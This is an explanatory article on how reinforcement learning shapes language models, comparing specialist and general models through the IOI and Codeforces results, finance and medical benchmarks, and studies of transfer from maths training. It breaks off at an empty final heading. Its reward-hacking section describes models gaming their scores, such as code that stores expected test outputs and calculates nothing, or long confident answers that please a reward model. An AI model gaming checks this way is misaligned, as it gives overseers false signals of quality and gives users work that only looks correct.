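# Domain specialisation and general capability in AI models trained with reinforcement learning

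## What reinforcement learning changes in a model, and what counts as specialised

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring its answers and adjusting it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores can come from a person, a program or a second model. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use RL late in training. They can apply it to a broad mix of tasks or concentrate it on one field, such as programming or law, to produce a specialist model. Developers train and sell general models for use across many fields. Companies often advertise that their specialist models beat general ones, often based on tests they ran themselves.

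### The stages of training

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to compute probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In pretraining, developers adjust the parameters to improve these predictions on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The model acquires most of its knowledge at this stage, but it does not yet answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) notes that a pretrained model may respond to a question about the capital of France with more questions, about Germany and then Italy.

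Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer collects example answers and trains the model to imitate them, using the same next-token prediction as before. In the RL stage that follows, the model writes its own answers instead, and the algorithm uses only their scores to determine which to favour. This training is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on text it has just produced.

The stages differ a lot in size. For Tülu 3, a family of open models from 2024, Lambert gives about a million example answers for SFT, about a million pairs of answers with the preferred one marked, and only about 10,000 questions with checkable answers for RL. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, used 147,000 hours of processor time on RL for its R1 model, about 5% of the 2.8 million it used to pretrain the underlying model. That share has been rising across the industry since. The "base model" in a round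 of RL is the model the round starts from, whether it is fresh from pretraining or already a finished product.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Take a single maths question. The model writes four answers, and a program compares each final result with the known one and returns the scores 1, 0, 0, 1. The group average is 0.5, so the two correct answers lie 0.5 above it and the two wrong ones 0.5 below. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group, which is also 0.5, gives each answer its "advantage": +1, −1, −1, +1. As a formula, for answer *i* with score *r*:

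$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where *G* is the number of answers in the group. The algorithm then changes the parameters so that every token of the first and fourth answers becomes likelier and every token of the second and third less likely. A cap known as clipping stops the push once a token's probability has moved a set distance from where it stood when the model wrote the answer.

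This method, group relative policy optimisation, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's report on a mathematics model. An older method trains a second network of similar size to estimate what score to expect, whereas this one uses the group's average score. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and scored them with a learned model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the same rule with scores of 1 and 0 from a checker, as in the example.

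When all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. When just one is right, the average is 0.25, the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. Lambert reports that some researchers skip dividing by the standard deviation, because it gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Without that step, the one correct answer would get only +0.75. This may be a drawback, since a model can learn the most from questions it almost never solves.

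### Two objectives that differ in one term

RL from human feedback (RLHF) uses a preference reward. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to give the preferred answer the higher number. In the usual version a lead of one point corresponds to a chance of about 73% that a person would prefer that answer. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, set out the goal of the training, which in a shorter notation is to make this quantity as large as possible:

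$$J(\theta)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]}_{\text{average score}}\;-\;\beta\times\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}_{\text{average drift}}$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is an answer the model samples for it, and 𝔼 is the average over prompts and answers. The model being trained is π, with parameters θ, and the reward model *r* scores the answer. The last term, also an average over prompts, penalises the model for drifting from π_ref, a frozen copy usually taken just before RL. The number β sets the strength of this penalty.

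RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps all of this and swaps the reward:

$$r_{\mathrm{ver}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{ans}(y)\equiv a(x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where ans(*y*) is the final result in the model's answer and *a*(*x*) the known correct one. For code, a set of tests takes the place of the known result. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, describes it in just these terms, as the RLHF objective with a checking function where the reward model was. A rubric reward, in which a judge (usually another model) marks the answer against a written list of criteria, fits into the same slot. The penalty is optional in practice: *Sparsity Curse* (2026) calls it a common addition, and Yin and colleagues set β to zero in their own runs.

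KL divergence, the quantity inside the penalty, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To estimate it, a developer samples answers from the trained model, divides the trained model's probability for each answer by the reference model's, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the reference model splits 50/50 between them. If the trained model does the same, the divergence is zero. At 90/10 it is about 0.37, and at 99/1 about 0.64. The measure is asymmetric, and it rises most when the trained model favours answers that the reference model made very unlikely. In experiments that Lambert describes, KL divergence also tracks how much old skill a model loses.

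The penalised objective has an exact best solution. In Lambert's derivation, the ideal trained model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by *e* to the power of reward divided by β, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time, the ideal model solves it about 40% of the time when β is 1 and about 65% when β is 0.5. An answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward. Real training never quite reaches this ideal, and a language model seldom gives any text a probability of exactly zero, but in general RL of this kind shifts probability among answers the model could already produce.

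Lambert uses the term "elicitation theory" for the broader idea that later training draws out abilities a model gained in pretraining. He expects it to hold for the lighter training that is useful for specialising a model, but not for the compute-heavy RL behind leading models. If he is right, the choice of base model puts a fairly hard limit on how capable a lightly trained specialist can become.

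### Reward hacking

Every reward stands in for something the developer wants but cannot measure directly. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. With preference rewards, a common result is long, confident answers that score well but are not useful. In the general pattern Lambert describes, the training score keeps climbing while real quality peaks and then falls. He cites a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and ran RL against one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other.

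Checkable answers remove the errors of a learned scorer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that RLVR can then fail only when an answer passes the check without being correct. That is a large exception, though. Lambert illustrates code checking with a Fibonacci function and three tests, on the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A program that stores those three outputs and calculates nothing would earn full marks. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) treats both hand-written rules and reward models as open to hacking, which seems the safer description. The risk is probably worse for specialised models, because their training repeatedly uses the same narrow set of checks, and their makers may use very similar checks to report how good the models are.

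### Three things people mean by "specialised"

"Specialised" can mean that a model scores higher in a field than it did before, that it has got worse at everything else, or that it fits a particular product, including its tools, its document formats and the requests its users actually send.

Suppose a base model scores 60 in law and 60 outside it. After RL on legal tasks, one version scores 75 in law and 70 outside it, while another scores 75 and 55. A law firm that tests only legal work could not tell them apart. The first version improved outside law through transfer, the effect that training in one field has on skill in another, so it is a better general model that is strongest in law. The second gained 15 points in law but lost 5 elsewhere, a loss called forgetting. Neither pair of scores shows how well a model fits a product. Both versions might do badly inside the firm's own document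 system if neither had practised with its search tool, and a model that scores 68 in law but has practised in that system could serve the firm better than either.

RL on one set of tasks can raise a model's scores on other tests or leave them steady. In DeepSeek's own tests, RL on questions related to two English maths benchmarks raised a model of 7 billion parameters from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K (school word problems) and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH (competition problems). Scores also rose on two Chinese maths tests that had no questions in the RL data, from 73.2% to 79.6% on one and from 84.6% to 88.8% on the other. *DeepSeekMath* counts these as out-of-domain gains, which fits its definition, but a sceptic could object that the Chinese tests are still within the domain of maths. *Tulu 3* reports better results on GSM8K while performance on other tasks held steady.

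The losses in *DeepSeekMath* come from a different experiment, which used a much smaller model and further pretraining instead of RL. Training on code brought that model to 25.0% and 40.0% on two programming tests. Subsequent training on mathematics lowered those scores to 12.2% and 17.0%, but raised its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 25.0% (what guessing would give) to 36.2%. A single score for skill outside mathematics would have obscured these opposite changes. When DeepSeek mixed code and mathematics in one stage, the programming scores held up, at 29.3% and 39.4%, so the order and mixture of training mattered as well as its subject.

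### Which reward, and which tasks

The question of whether RL makes specialists has two parts. The first is whether checkable answers narrow a model more than human preferences do, and the second is what happens, whatever the reward, when all the training tasks come from one field. Yin and colleagues call the kind of reward "what" and the choice of tasks "where", and point out that ordinary comparisons change both together. For example, one model trains on mathematics with checked answers and another on open conversation with a preference reward, each with its own data and training procedure. If the first turns out better at mathematics, the cause could be the checked answers or the mathematics tasks. Separating the two effects requires changing only the reward while the prompts stay the same, and then the reverse, as Yin and colleagues did.

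A preference reward can score an answer to almost anything, while a verifier needs a known result or a test, so choosing RLVR restricts the tasks a model can be trained on. Programming and mathematics qualify easily, but much professional work is more like writing a well-judged letter to a client, which has no answer key.

### Why build a specialist at all

The simplest argument for specialist models is cost. A small model is cheaper to run than a large one, and concentrated training can make up for its size. In early 2024, DeepSeek reported that its 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.7% on MATH, well ahead of the 32.6% scored by its 67-billion-parameter general chat model. A second argument is that some knowledge is private. A bank's case files or a hospital's records are not on the public web, so a model cannot learn what is in them from pretraining on public text. This argument is weaker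 if a general model can look the documents up when it needs them. Third, a company that runs its own RL can fit a model to its needs by training it on the company's own tasks, inside its own tools, and against its own idea of a good result.

Defenders of general models cite transfer between fields. If training in one field improves performance in others, a model trained on everything gets better at law partly through its training in mathematics, and a specialist loses some of that benefit. They also argue that pretraining is expensive and a general model can spread its cost over customers in every field. This second argument is weaker where there are good open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download and train further. A specialist's developer can start from one of these and pay only for the last stages of training. For R1, RL took about a twentieth of the computing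 that pretraining did.

Rapid replacement may be the harder problem for companies that build specialised models. A company that spends months on a legal model may find that the next general model does the same work better before the legal model has earned back its cost. The company can repeat the training on a newer base model if its tasks, checks and records of expert judgement work just as well there, but it has little left to sell if they only helped close a gap that the newer model no longer has.

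## OpenAI's programming-contest model and the general model that overtook it

In 2024 OpenAI trained a version of its o1 model for a single event, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. By February 2025 its next general model, o3, had scored higher on the same problems. OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares the two models. The specialist's official olympiad score comes from the live contest, and OpenAI measured the other scores itself. General models had already overtaken specialists in finance and medicine in 2023. In all three comparisons, the general model differed from the specialist in much more than breadth, which weakens the comparisons.

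### Finance and medicine in 2023

Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained BloombergGPT from scratch using only pretraining, with no RL, on 569 billion tokens, about half of them from financial news, company filings and similar text. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) compares the model with three open general models. The largest, BLOOM, has 176 billion parameters to BloombergGPT's 50.6 billion and took more than twice as much compute to train. Yet BloombergGPT scored 75 and BLOOM 53 on FiQA, a test of classifying financial news and posts as positive or negative.

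OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month, March 2023. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, ran it on the public tests that Bloomberg had used. GPT-4 scored 88 on FiQA. On ConvFinQA, whose questions require calculations from financial reports, it scored 76%, against 43% for BloombergGPT. BloombergGPT kept a small lead, 61 to 57, at picking out the names of people, places and organisations in financial agreements. Li and colleagues copied BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper, so small differences mean little. BERT, a much smaller and older model, beat both at classifying headlines after fine-tuning on that task alone, scoring 95 against 86 for GPT-4 and 82 for BloombergGPT.

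Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did better because it was larger. It also had RLHF, which BloombergGPT lacked. GPT-4's win therefore doesn't show that the financial text was useless. Although only a third of BLOOM's training text was English, the comparison with BLOOM suggests that the financial text helped BloombergGPT a good deal and that GPT-4's other advantages were bigger.

In medicine, Google made Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning a general model on medical questions. It scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4, with five example questions in its prompt, scored 81.4%, and it trailed Med-PaLM 2 on seven of nine medical tests. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, then used a method called Medprompt to raise GPT-4's MedQA score to 90.2% without changing its parameters.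 For each test question, Medprompt finds the five most similar questions in a set with known answers and adds them to the prompt, with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for them. GPT-4 then answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and Medprompt selects the most common answer.

Medprompt still drew on a set of medical questions, so the general model had some domain-specific help. The two systems also started from different base models, so the result doesn't show how much medical tuning adds to either base model. Extra computation at answer time doesn't explain the gap, because Med-PaLM 2 used as many as 44 calls per question. Nori and colleagues, nearly all of them at Microsoft, could not rule out that GPT-4 had seen some test questions during training.

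o1-preview soon overtook Medprompt. This early version of o1 had learned through RL to reason at length before answering. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) found that it scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain prompt. Adding five examples to the prompt lowered its score, though taking a majority vote over several runs still helped.

### How OpenAI specialised o1-ioi

The olympiad sets six problems worth 100 points each, and a contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem. Each problem has several subtasks, and the contestant's best attempt at each subtask counts.

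OpenAI resumed RL from the finished o1 and concentrated it on hard programming problems. The model practised writing C++ programs, running them, correcting them and answering in the contest's format. OpenAI then designed a procedure for choosing what to submit:

1. OpenAI turned each problem into one prompt per subtask, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each.
2. The model also wrote programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the problem's rules. OpenAI kept 256 inputs per subtask, each of which at least 75% of the checkers had accepted.
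3. The system ran every candidate on these inputs and grouped the programs whose outputs matched on all of them. Correct programs tend to land together, since there are many ways to be wrong but usually one right output.
4. The system ranked the groups by the average score of their programs, using a learned scorer and the tests each program had failed. It subtracted a penalty for every submission already made from a group. OpenAI tuned the weights by simulating earlier olympiads.
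5. The system submitted the top program from the top group for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest, and stopped work on a subtask once it had full marks.

In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty programs picked at random would have scored about 156, so the selection procedure added nearly 60 points. OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, without selection, and the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written much better programs than the 50 the procedure selected.

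OpenAI also simulated recent contests from Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers, and allowed ten submissions per problem. The ratings work like Elo ratings in chess. For two competitors with ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the chance that A places above B is

$$P(A \text{ above } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

| System | How it chose submissions | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score |
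|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | no special strategy | 1673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi | no special strategy | 1807 | 156 (50 random submissions); 362.14 (10,000 submissions) |
| o1-ioi | rejected programs that failed the public tests | 2092 | not reported |
| o1-ioi | full hand-built procedure | 2214 | 213 (50 submissions) |
| o3 | learned scorer on Codeforces; most computing used at the IOI | 2724 | 395.64 (50 submissions) |

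The full o1-ioi system was rated 541 points higher than o1. Additional RL on code contributed 134 of those points, enough by the rating formula for a 68% chance of placing above o1. The hand-built selection process contributed the other 407, about three times as many, and most of those came from discarding programs that failed the public tests.

### What o3 did without the machinery

For o3, OpenAI dropped the subtask prompts, the generated test inputs and the groups. The model received each olympiad problem whole and wrote 1,024 answers to it. OpenAI submitted the 50 answers to each problem that had used the most compute, and these scored 395.64 points in total.

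o3 did some of the checking within its own reasoning. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second, slower program that was simple enough to trust, and compared the two programs' outputs on small inputs. OpenAI reports that this behaviour emerged from RL and that nobody designed it. It serves a similar purpose to the groups of matching programs in o1-ioi, but within a single answer.

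o3's Codeforces rating of 2724 reflects the combined performance of the model and a learned scorer. o3 wrote 1,162 programs per problem, and the scorer ranked them to pick the ten submissions. For one problem in the December 2023 contest "Good Bye 2023", only 6 of the 1,162 programs were correct. The ranked system solved it with no failed attempts, although ten random picks would have included a correct program only about 5% of the time. OpenAI removed the strategies that people had written for this type of contest but kept large-scale sampling and automatic selection.

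The olympiad comparison is also somewhat uneven, because o1-ioi competed live and OpenAI ran o3 on the problems afterwards. This was a later version of o3 than the one tested on Codeforces, and it had more recent training data. OpenAI says this data predates the contest, and its search for leaked problems found none.

### What o3 had more of

o3 had more RL than o1, the model from which o1-ioi started. OpenAI says that it trained o3 with "significantly greater compute resources" but gives no amounts. Any of that difference could have produced the higher scores, and none of it has to do with being general.

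Much of the extra training probably involved code. During training, OpenAI tracked o3's progress on a validation set of Codeforces problems, mostly from the site's easier division, and built the harder test only once those results looked very strong. A model is also unlikely to learn to check a fast program against a slow one without a lot of programming practice. So o3 was trained and used for a wide range of tasks, but its training very likely included intensive work in the specialist's field.

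A fair test of specialisation would give o3 the same extra stage of coding RL that o1 received and compare the result with plain o3, but OpenAI has published no such test. Its only comparison from a shared starting point is between o1 and o1-ioi, where training on the field helped. The case is therefore stronger evidence against hand-built selection procedures than against training on a field, the approach Cursor used for its coding model Composer and Harvey used for its legal models. Still, a newer general model can quickly overtake a specialised one, as o3 did when it finished 510 rating points above the full specialist system.

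OpenAI also tested o1 and o3 on practical software engineering but reported no such results for o1-ioi, so people outside the company cannot tell whether the additional training on contest problems made it worse at other tasks.

### Contest results since then

OpenAI entered several general reasoning models in the 2025 olympiad without training a special one, and used another model and a simple rule to choose among their answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025), the system reached gold level under the 50-submission limit and ranked sixth against 330 human contestants. The best of the models had just reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI used it unchanged.

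At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, a contest for university teams, GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems and an experimental OpenAI model solved the remaining one after nine submissions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also reached gold level. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports these results, along with those of an exhibition match in Japan in July 2026. In the match's algorithm division, an OpenAI system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the system also won the other division, where contestants look for the best solution they can find to an open-ended problem. An OpenAI model had come second in that division a year earlier.

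OpenAI sponsored the AtCoder event, but the match was public and against some of the world's best programmers, so the score is more credible than a benchmark score that a company produces in private. The claim that these models are general rests on OpenAI's statement that it did not train them for particular contests. If true, that rules out another o1-ioi, but OpenAI could still have trained them heavily on contest programming in general, and it has not published how much of its RL training is on code.

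Selection at answer time has not disappeared. In 2025 Noam Brown of OpenAI suggested that within a year the model alone might outperform any system his team could build around it. The 2026 winner was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with what OpenAI's Borys Minaiev called a small harness, which let it use more computing during the contest. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2026) also use extra computing at answer time to bring open-weight models to gold level in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*. No AI score from the August 2026 olympiad appears to be public, but the top human scored 498.27 points, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026).

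### A contrary example from chess

In *When Smaller Models Win*, an essay on O'Reilly's website, Rosenblat (2026) uses chess to argue that specialised systems can still beat general ones. Stockfish, a chess program that runs on an ordinary computer, beats grandmasters, while general chatbots have often broken the rules within a few moves. The gap is real, but Stockfish is a poor example of a specialised language model because it relies on a search algorithm built for chess. Rosenblat reports no results from a match between Stockfish and a chatbot.

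In the essay's one experiment, described in a footnote, Rosenblat used a home computer to train a 15-million-parameter language model on chess. It predicted a human player's next move 27% of the time, but he did not give a general model the same test for comparison. Predicting what a person will play is also a different skill from playing well. Some of his other examples are more relevant, such as LiteResearcher, a 4-billion-parameter model that beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some search benchmarks, but he doesn't give the scores or say who measured them.

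Better evidence comes from another footnote, where Rosenblat writes that AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, beats even Stockfish. AlphaZero was trained with RL in a single field, and its reward was the result of the game, which anyone can check. Solutions in contest programming can also be checked easily and reliably, yet general models came out ahead there. This may be because of what the developers of general models choose to train on. Many of their customers pay for code and very few pay for chess, so a specialist's lead is probably safest in a field that those developers have little reason to enter.

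## Training on mathematics alone and testing in other fields

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how contest training affected o1-ioi's other skills, but researchers have measured such side effects in smaller open-weight models. They usually train on mathematics because it has many problems with known answers. RL on mathematics tends to raise scores in several other fields and does little damage. The gains are uneven, and some of them probably come from models learning to put their answers where the marking program checks for them.

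### Two ways to learn the same problems

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, solely on mathematics, using 47,000 problems. One version learned by RL. It wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a checker rewarded those with the correct final result. Another learned by SFT, imitating solutions that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had written in its "thinking" mode, which works through a problem at length. The researchers kept only the solutions that reached the right answer. Each version went through the problems about one and a half times.

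Huan and colleagues then ran both versions and the base model on twelve tests, with these results in per cent:

| Group | Test | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 (school contest) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Mathematics | AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Mathematics | MATH500 (competition problems) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Mathematics | OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
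| Other reasoning | GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Other reasoning | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Other reasoning | ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Other reasoning | HeadQA (health-care exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Non-reasoning | CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Non-reasoning | MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
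| Non-reasoning | IFEval (following exact instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Non-reasoning | HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The RL model beat the base model on all twelve tests. The SFT model came close to the RL model on most of the mathematics tests but scored below the base model on seven of the twelve overall. On the non-reasoning tests, the SFT model averaged 21.1%, the base model 45.7% and the RL model 53.2%.

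Some of these scores look too low to reflect skill alone. HaluEval asks a model to tell factual statements from invented ones, so random guessing should score about 50%, yet the SFT model scored 2.3%, probably because it failed to give a plain answer in the expected form. When Huan and colleagues asked it for an email to a boss, it included "Hmm" and "Wait" in its response, as if it were still doing mathematics. That is a real fault, but it differs from losing knowledge. The base model's 10.7% on ACPBench, a multiple-choice test, also looks suspiciously low. Both trained versions scored above 65%, so part of the apparent transfer to planning was likely just learning to answer multiple-choice questions properly.

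Huan and colleagues also set the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter adjustment, 50 times higher for SFT than for RL, so some of the damage from SFT may come from larger adjustments rather than from imitation.

### The Transferability Index

To compare models that started from different places, Huan and colleagues devised a Transferability Index (TI). It divides a model's average relative gain outside mathematics by its average relative gain in mathematics:

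$$\mathrm{TI}=100\times\frac{\text{average of }d_t\text{ over the tests outside mathematics}}{\text{average of }d_t\text{ over the mathematics tests}},\qquad d_t=\frac{\text{new}_t-\text{old}_t}{\text{old}_t}$$

Here *d*<sub>*t*</sub> is the relative gain on test *t*, calculated from the base model's score (old) and the trained model's score (new). Huan and colleagues calculate one index for other reasoning tasks and another for non-reasoning tasks. When skill in mathematics rises, an index is positive if skill in the other tasks also rises and negative if it falls.

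The RL model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 13.0 to 55.7, a relative gain of 3.28. The relative gains on the other three mathematics tests were 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, and the average of all four was 1.759. On the non-reasoning tests, the relative gains were 1.82 for CoQA, 0.09 for MC-TACO, 0.01 for IFEval and 0.14 for HaluEval, averaging 0.516. Dividing 0.516 by 1.759 and multiplying by 100 gives an index of 29.3. The same calculation gives −41.2 for the SFT model.

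The sign of the index is informative, but its size is much less so. CoQA alone accounts for almost 90% of the RL model's non-reasoning gain, because the base model scored only 10.0 on it. Without CoQA, the index falls from 29.3 to about 4.6. A small gain in mathematics can also inflate the index, because that gain is the denominator. Huan and colleagues also trained a version on solutions from Qwen3-32B's "no-think" mode, which leaves out the long reasoning. That version's mathematics average rose only from 27.7% to 32.3%, and its index for other reasoning was 741.5, by far the highest of the three trained versions.

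For other reasoning, the paper reports an index of 79.6 for RL and 68.6 for SFT with thinking. Recalculating from the published scores gives 83.9 and 85.7, which would put SFT slightly ahead. Both numbers are high mainly because of ACPBench, where the base score was very low. Without ACPBench, the index is about 15 for RL and just below zero for SFT. This better matches the table, where RL improved programming and health-care scores and SFT lowered both.

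### What the wider survey adds

Before this experiment, Huan and colleagues had tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models, most of them built by other groups. Their published breakdown covers nine models trained with SFT and six trained with RL. All nine SFT models had a negative index for non-reasoning tasks, from −3.1 to −166.3. Five of the six RL models had a positive index, and the sixth, DAPO-Qwen-32B, was at −6.8. Nearly every model improved on reasoning tasks outside mathematics, whether it was trained with SFT or RL.

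Unlike the controlled experiment, the survey mostly compares RL and SFT models with different starting points. Seven of the nine SFT models started from "instruct" models, which had already learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation. All six RL models started from base models, which had much less of that skill to lose. The survey's two General-Reasoner models offer a fairer comparison because both started from Qwen3-14B-Base and used the same 232,000 questions. The RL version scored 38.9 on the non-reasoning index and the SFT version scored −56.6. However, those questions covered chemistry and business as well as mathematics, so the result supports RL over SFT but provides little evidence about training on mathematics alone.

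*Math for AI* (2024) also reported limited benefits from imitation. Fine-tuning on collections of questions built around mathematics benchmarks brought no significant gains in broad reasoning, while further pretraining on large amounts of mathematical text helped more. The weak transfer from mathematics in older work may therefore have been due less to the subject than to the training method.

RL and SFT differ in more than the reward. Huan and colleagues switched off the KL penalty that developers often add in RL, so it can't explain the results here. Their RL model still stayed close to its base, with a KL divergence of 0.084 on MATH500 and 0.019 on IFEval, compared with 0.372 and 0.283 for the version that imitated "no-think" solutions. The 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* identifies on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own answers,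 as the key mechanism behind transfer, whether the training signal comes from RL or from supervised learning. If that is right, a checkable reward helps mainly because it comes with on-policy training, and a supervised method that also trains on-policy could work about as well.

The choice of RL algorithm seems to matter less. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) compares four methods on a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on mathematics. Trained with the group-average method described earlier in connection with DeepSeek, the model scored 28.3% on GPQA-Diamond and 48.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam. With the paper's own method, it scored 30.9% and 50.6%.

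### Six fields, trained separately

Mathematics may be unusual as a training field, so it helps to compare it with others. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, collected 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six fields: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, "simulation" (working out what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. To test transfer, they drew 3,000 problems from each field and ran RL on each set separately, starting from Qwen2.5 base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. One further run used all 18,000 problems.

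Models improved at mathematics, code and science after RL in other fields, but they improved little at logic, simulation and table problems unless the training included problems of the same kind. The pattern was very similar at both model sizes. In mathematics, code and science, scores rose most on the easier tests. RL in other fields helped considerably more with MATH500 and short programming exercises than with AIME or LiveCodeBench.

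The mixed run matched or beat the single-field runs on nearly everything. It used six times as much data, but no more problems from any one field than that field's own run. So the added fields caused little visible interference and sometimes helped. This is evidence against the view that a model must narrow its training to become good at something. A developer could add the problems from a single-field run to a general mixture and get much the same result.

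During each training run, the researchers tested the model on 13 tasks every ten steps, then kept the version with the best average across all of them. This makes transfer look somewhat better than it might in ordinary use, because a company building a specialist would more likely keep the version that did best in its own field, even if other skills had started to slip.

A smaller experiment shows how that could happen. Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics twice, once with the full range of problems and once with mostly hard ones. The model trained on mostly hard problems scored higher on AIME 2024 (21.7% against 15.8%) and on AMC, an easier contest (58.4% against 52.1%). But it scored lower on HumanEval, a set of basic programming exercises (73.1% against 82.3%), where its accuracy collapsed after roughly 100 steps of training. It also scored 3 points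 lower on HiTab, a test about tables, but 3.5 points higher on another table test. Describing a specialist only as "trained on mathematics" therefore leaves out the difficulty of the problems, which affects its other skills a good deal.

### Does pretraining decide what transfers?

Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference between fields. Their models' pretraining data included a lot of mathematics, code and science, so RL in almost any field could bring out skills the models already had. The data included far fewer logic puzzles and program traces, so the models had to learn those from suitable examples. Cheng and colleagues cite as evidence earlier work in which Qwen models got better at mathematics even when the rewards were random. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the models must already have had the ability.

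They also looked at pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If RL only makes existing abilities easier to reach, the base model should catch up given enough attempts. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up at 64 attempts with a version trained on all six fields. On Zebra puzzles, where the solver has to work out from clues who lives in which house, the trained model solved problems that the base model still missed. These results fit the idea that RL mostly draws out existing ability in mathematics but teaches new skill in logic. The 32-billion-parameter results fit it less well, because that base model never caught up on AIME within the range tested, although mathematics was just as common in its pretraining. The pass@k curves also changed with the sampling settings.

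The account remains a hypothesis, because the study didn't measure how much of each field the models had read. There are at least two other explanations. One is that the tests differed in difficulty. Models had some of their lowest starting scores on ARC-AGI, an abstract puzzle test in the logic group, and they also gained less from training in other fields on hard mathematics and code tests. When a model almost never solves a problem, it has little existing skill for better general habits to improve.

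The other explanation is that the training problems resembled the tests. Cheng and colleagues took the table problems from two collections, HiTab and MultiHiertt, and used held-out questions from both as tests. They compared their full 7-billion-parameter model, trained on all six fields, with two models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics. On HiTab, the full model scored 74.2%, against 54.1% and 50.4% for the mathematics models. On FinQA, which tests calculations from company reports and supplied none of the training problems, it scored 34.7%, slightly behind their 37.6% and 35.1%. At 32 billion parameters, all three were within a point of each other. Training on tables gave a big lead on tables from the same sources but not on financial reports, so at least some of the apparent in-field skill is familiarity with a particular dataset.

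Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose another mechanism in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They found both gains in other fields and forgetting in the Qwen and Gemma model families. They distinguish choosing a strategy from carrying it out on a particular problem, and argue that RL changes the choice. A habit such as checking a result by a second method could then help in several fields and waste effort in others. On this view, transfer depends on whether the same strategies work in both the training field and the new one. Pretraining exposure could also matter, since a model can only carry out a strategy in a field it knows something about.

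### Puzzles that programs can generate

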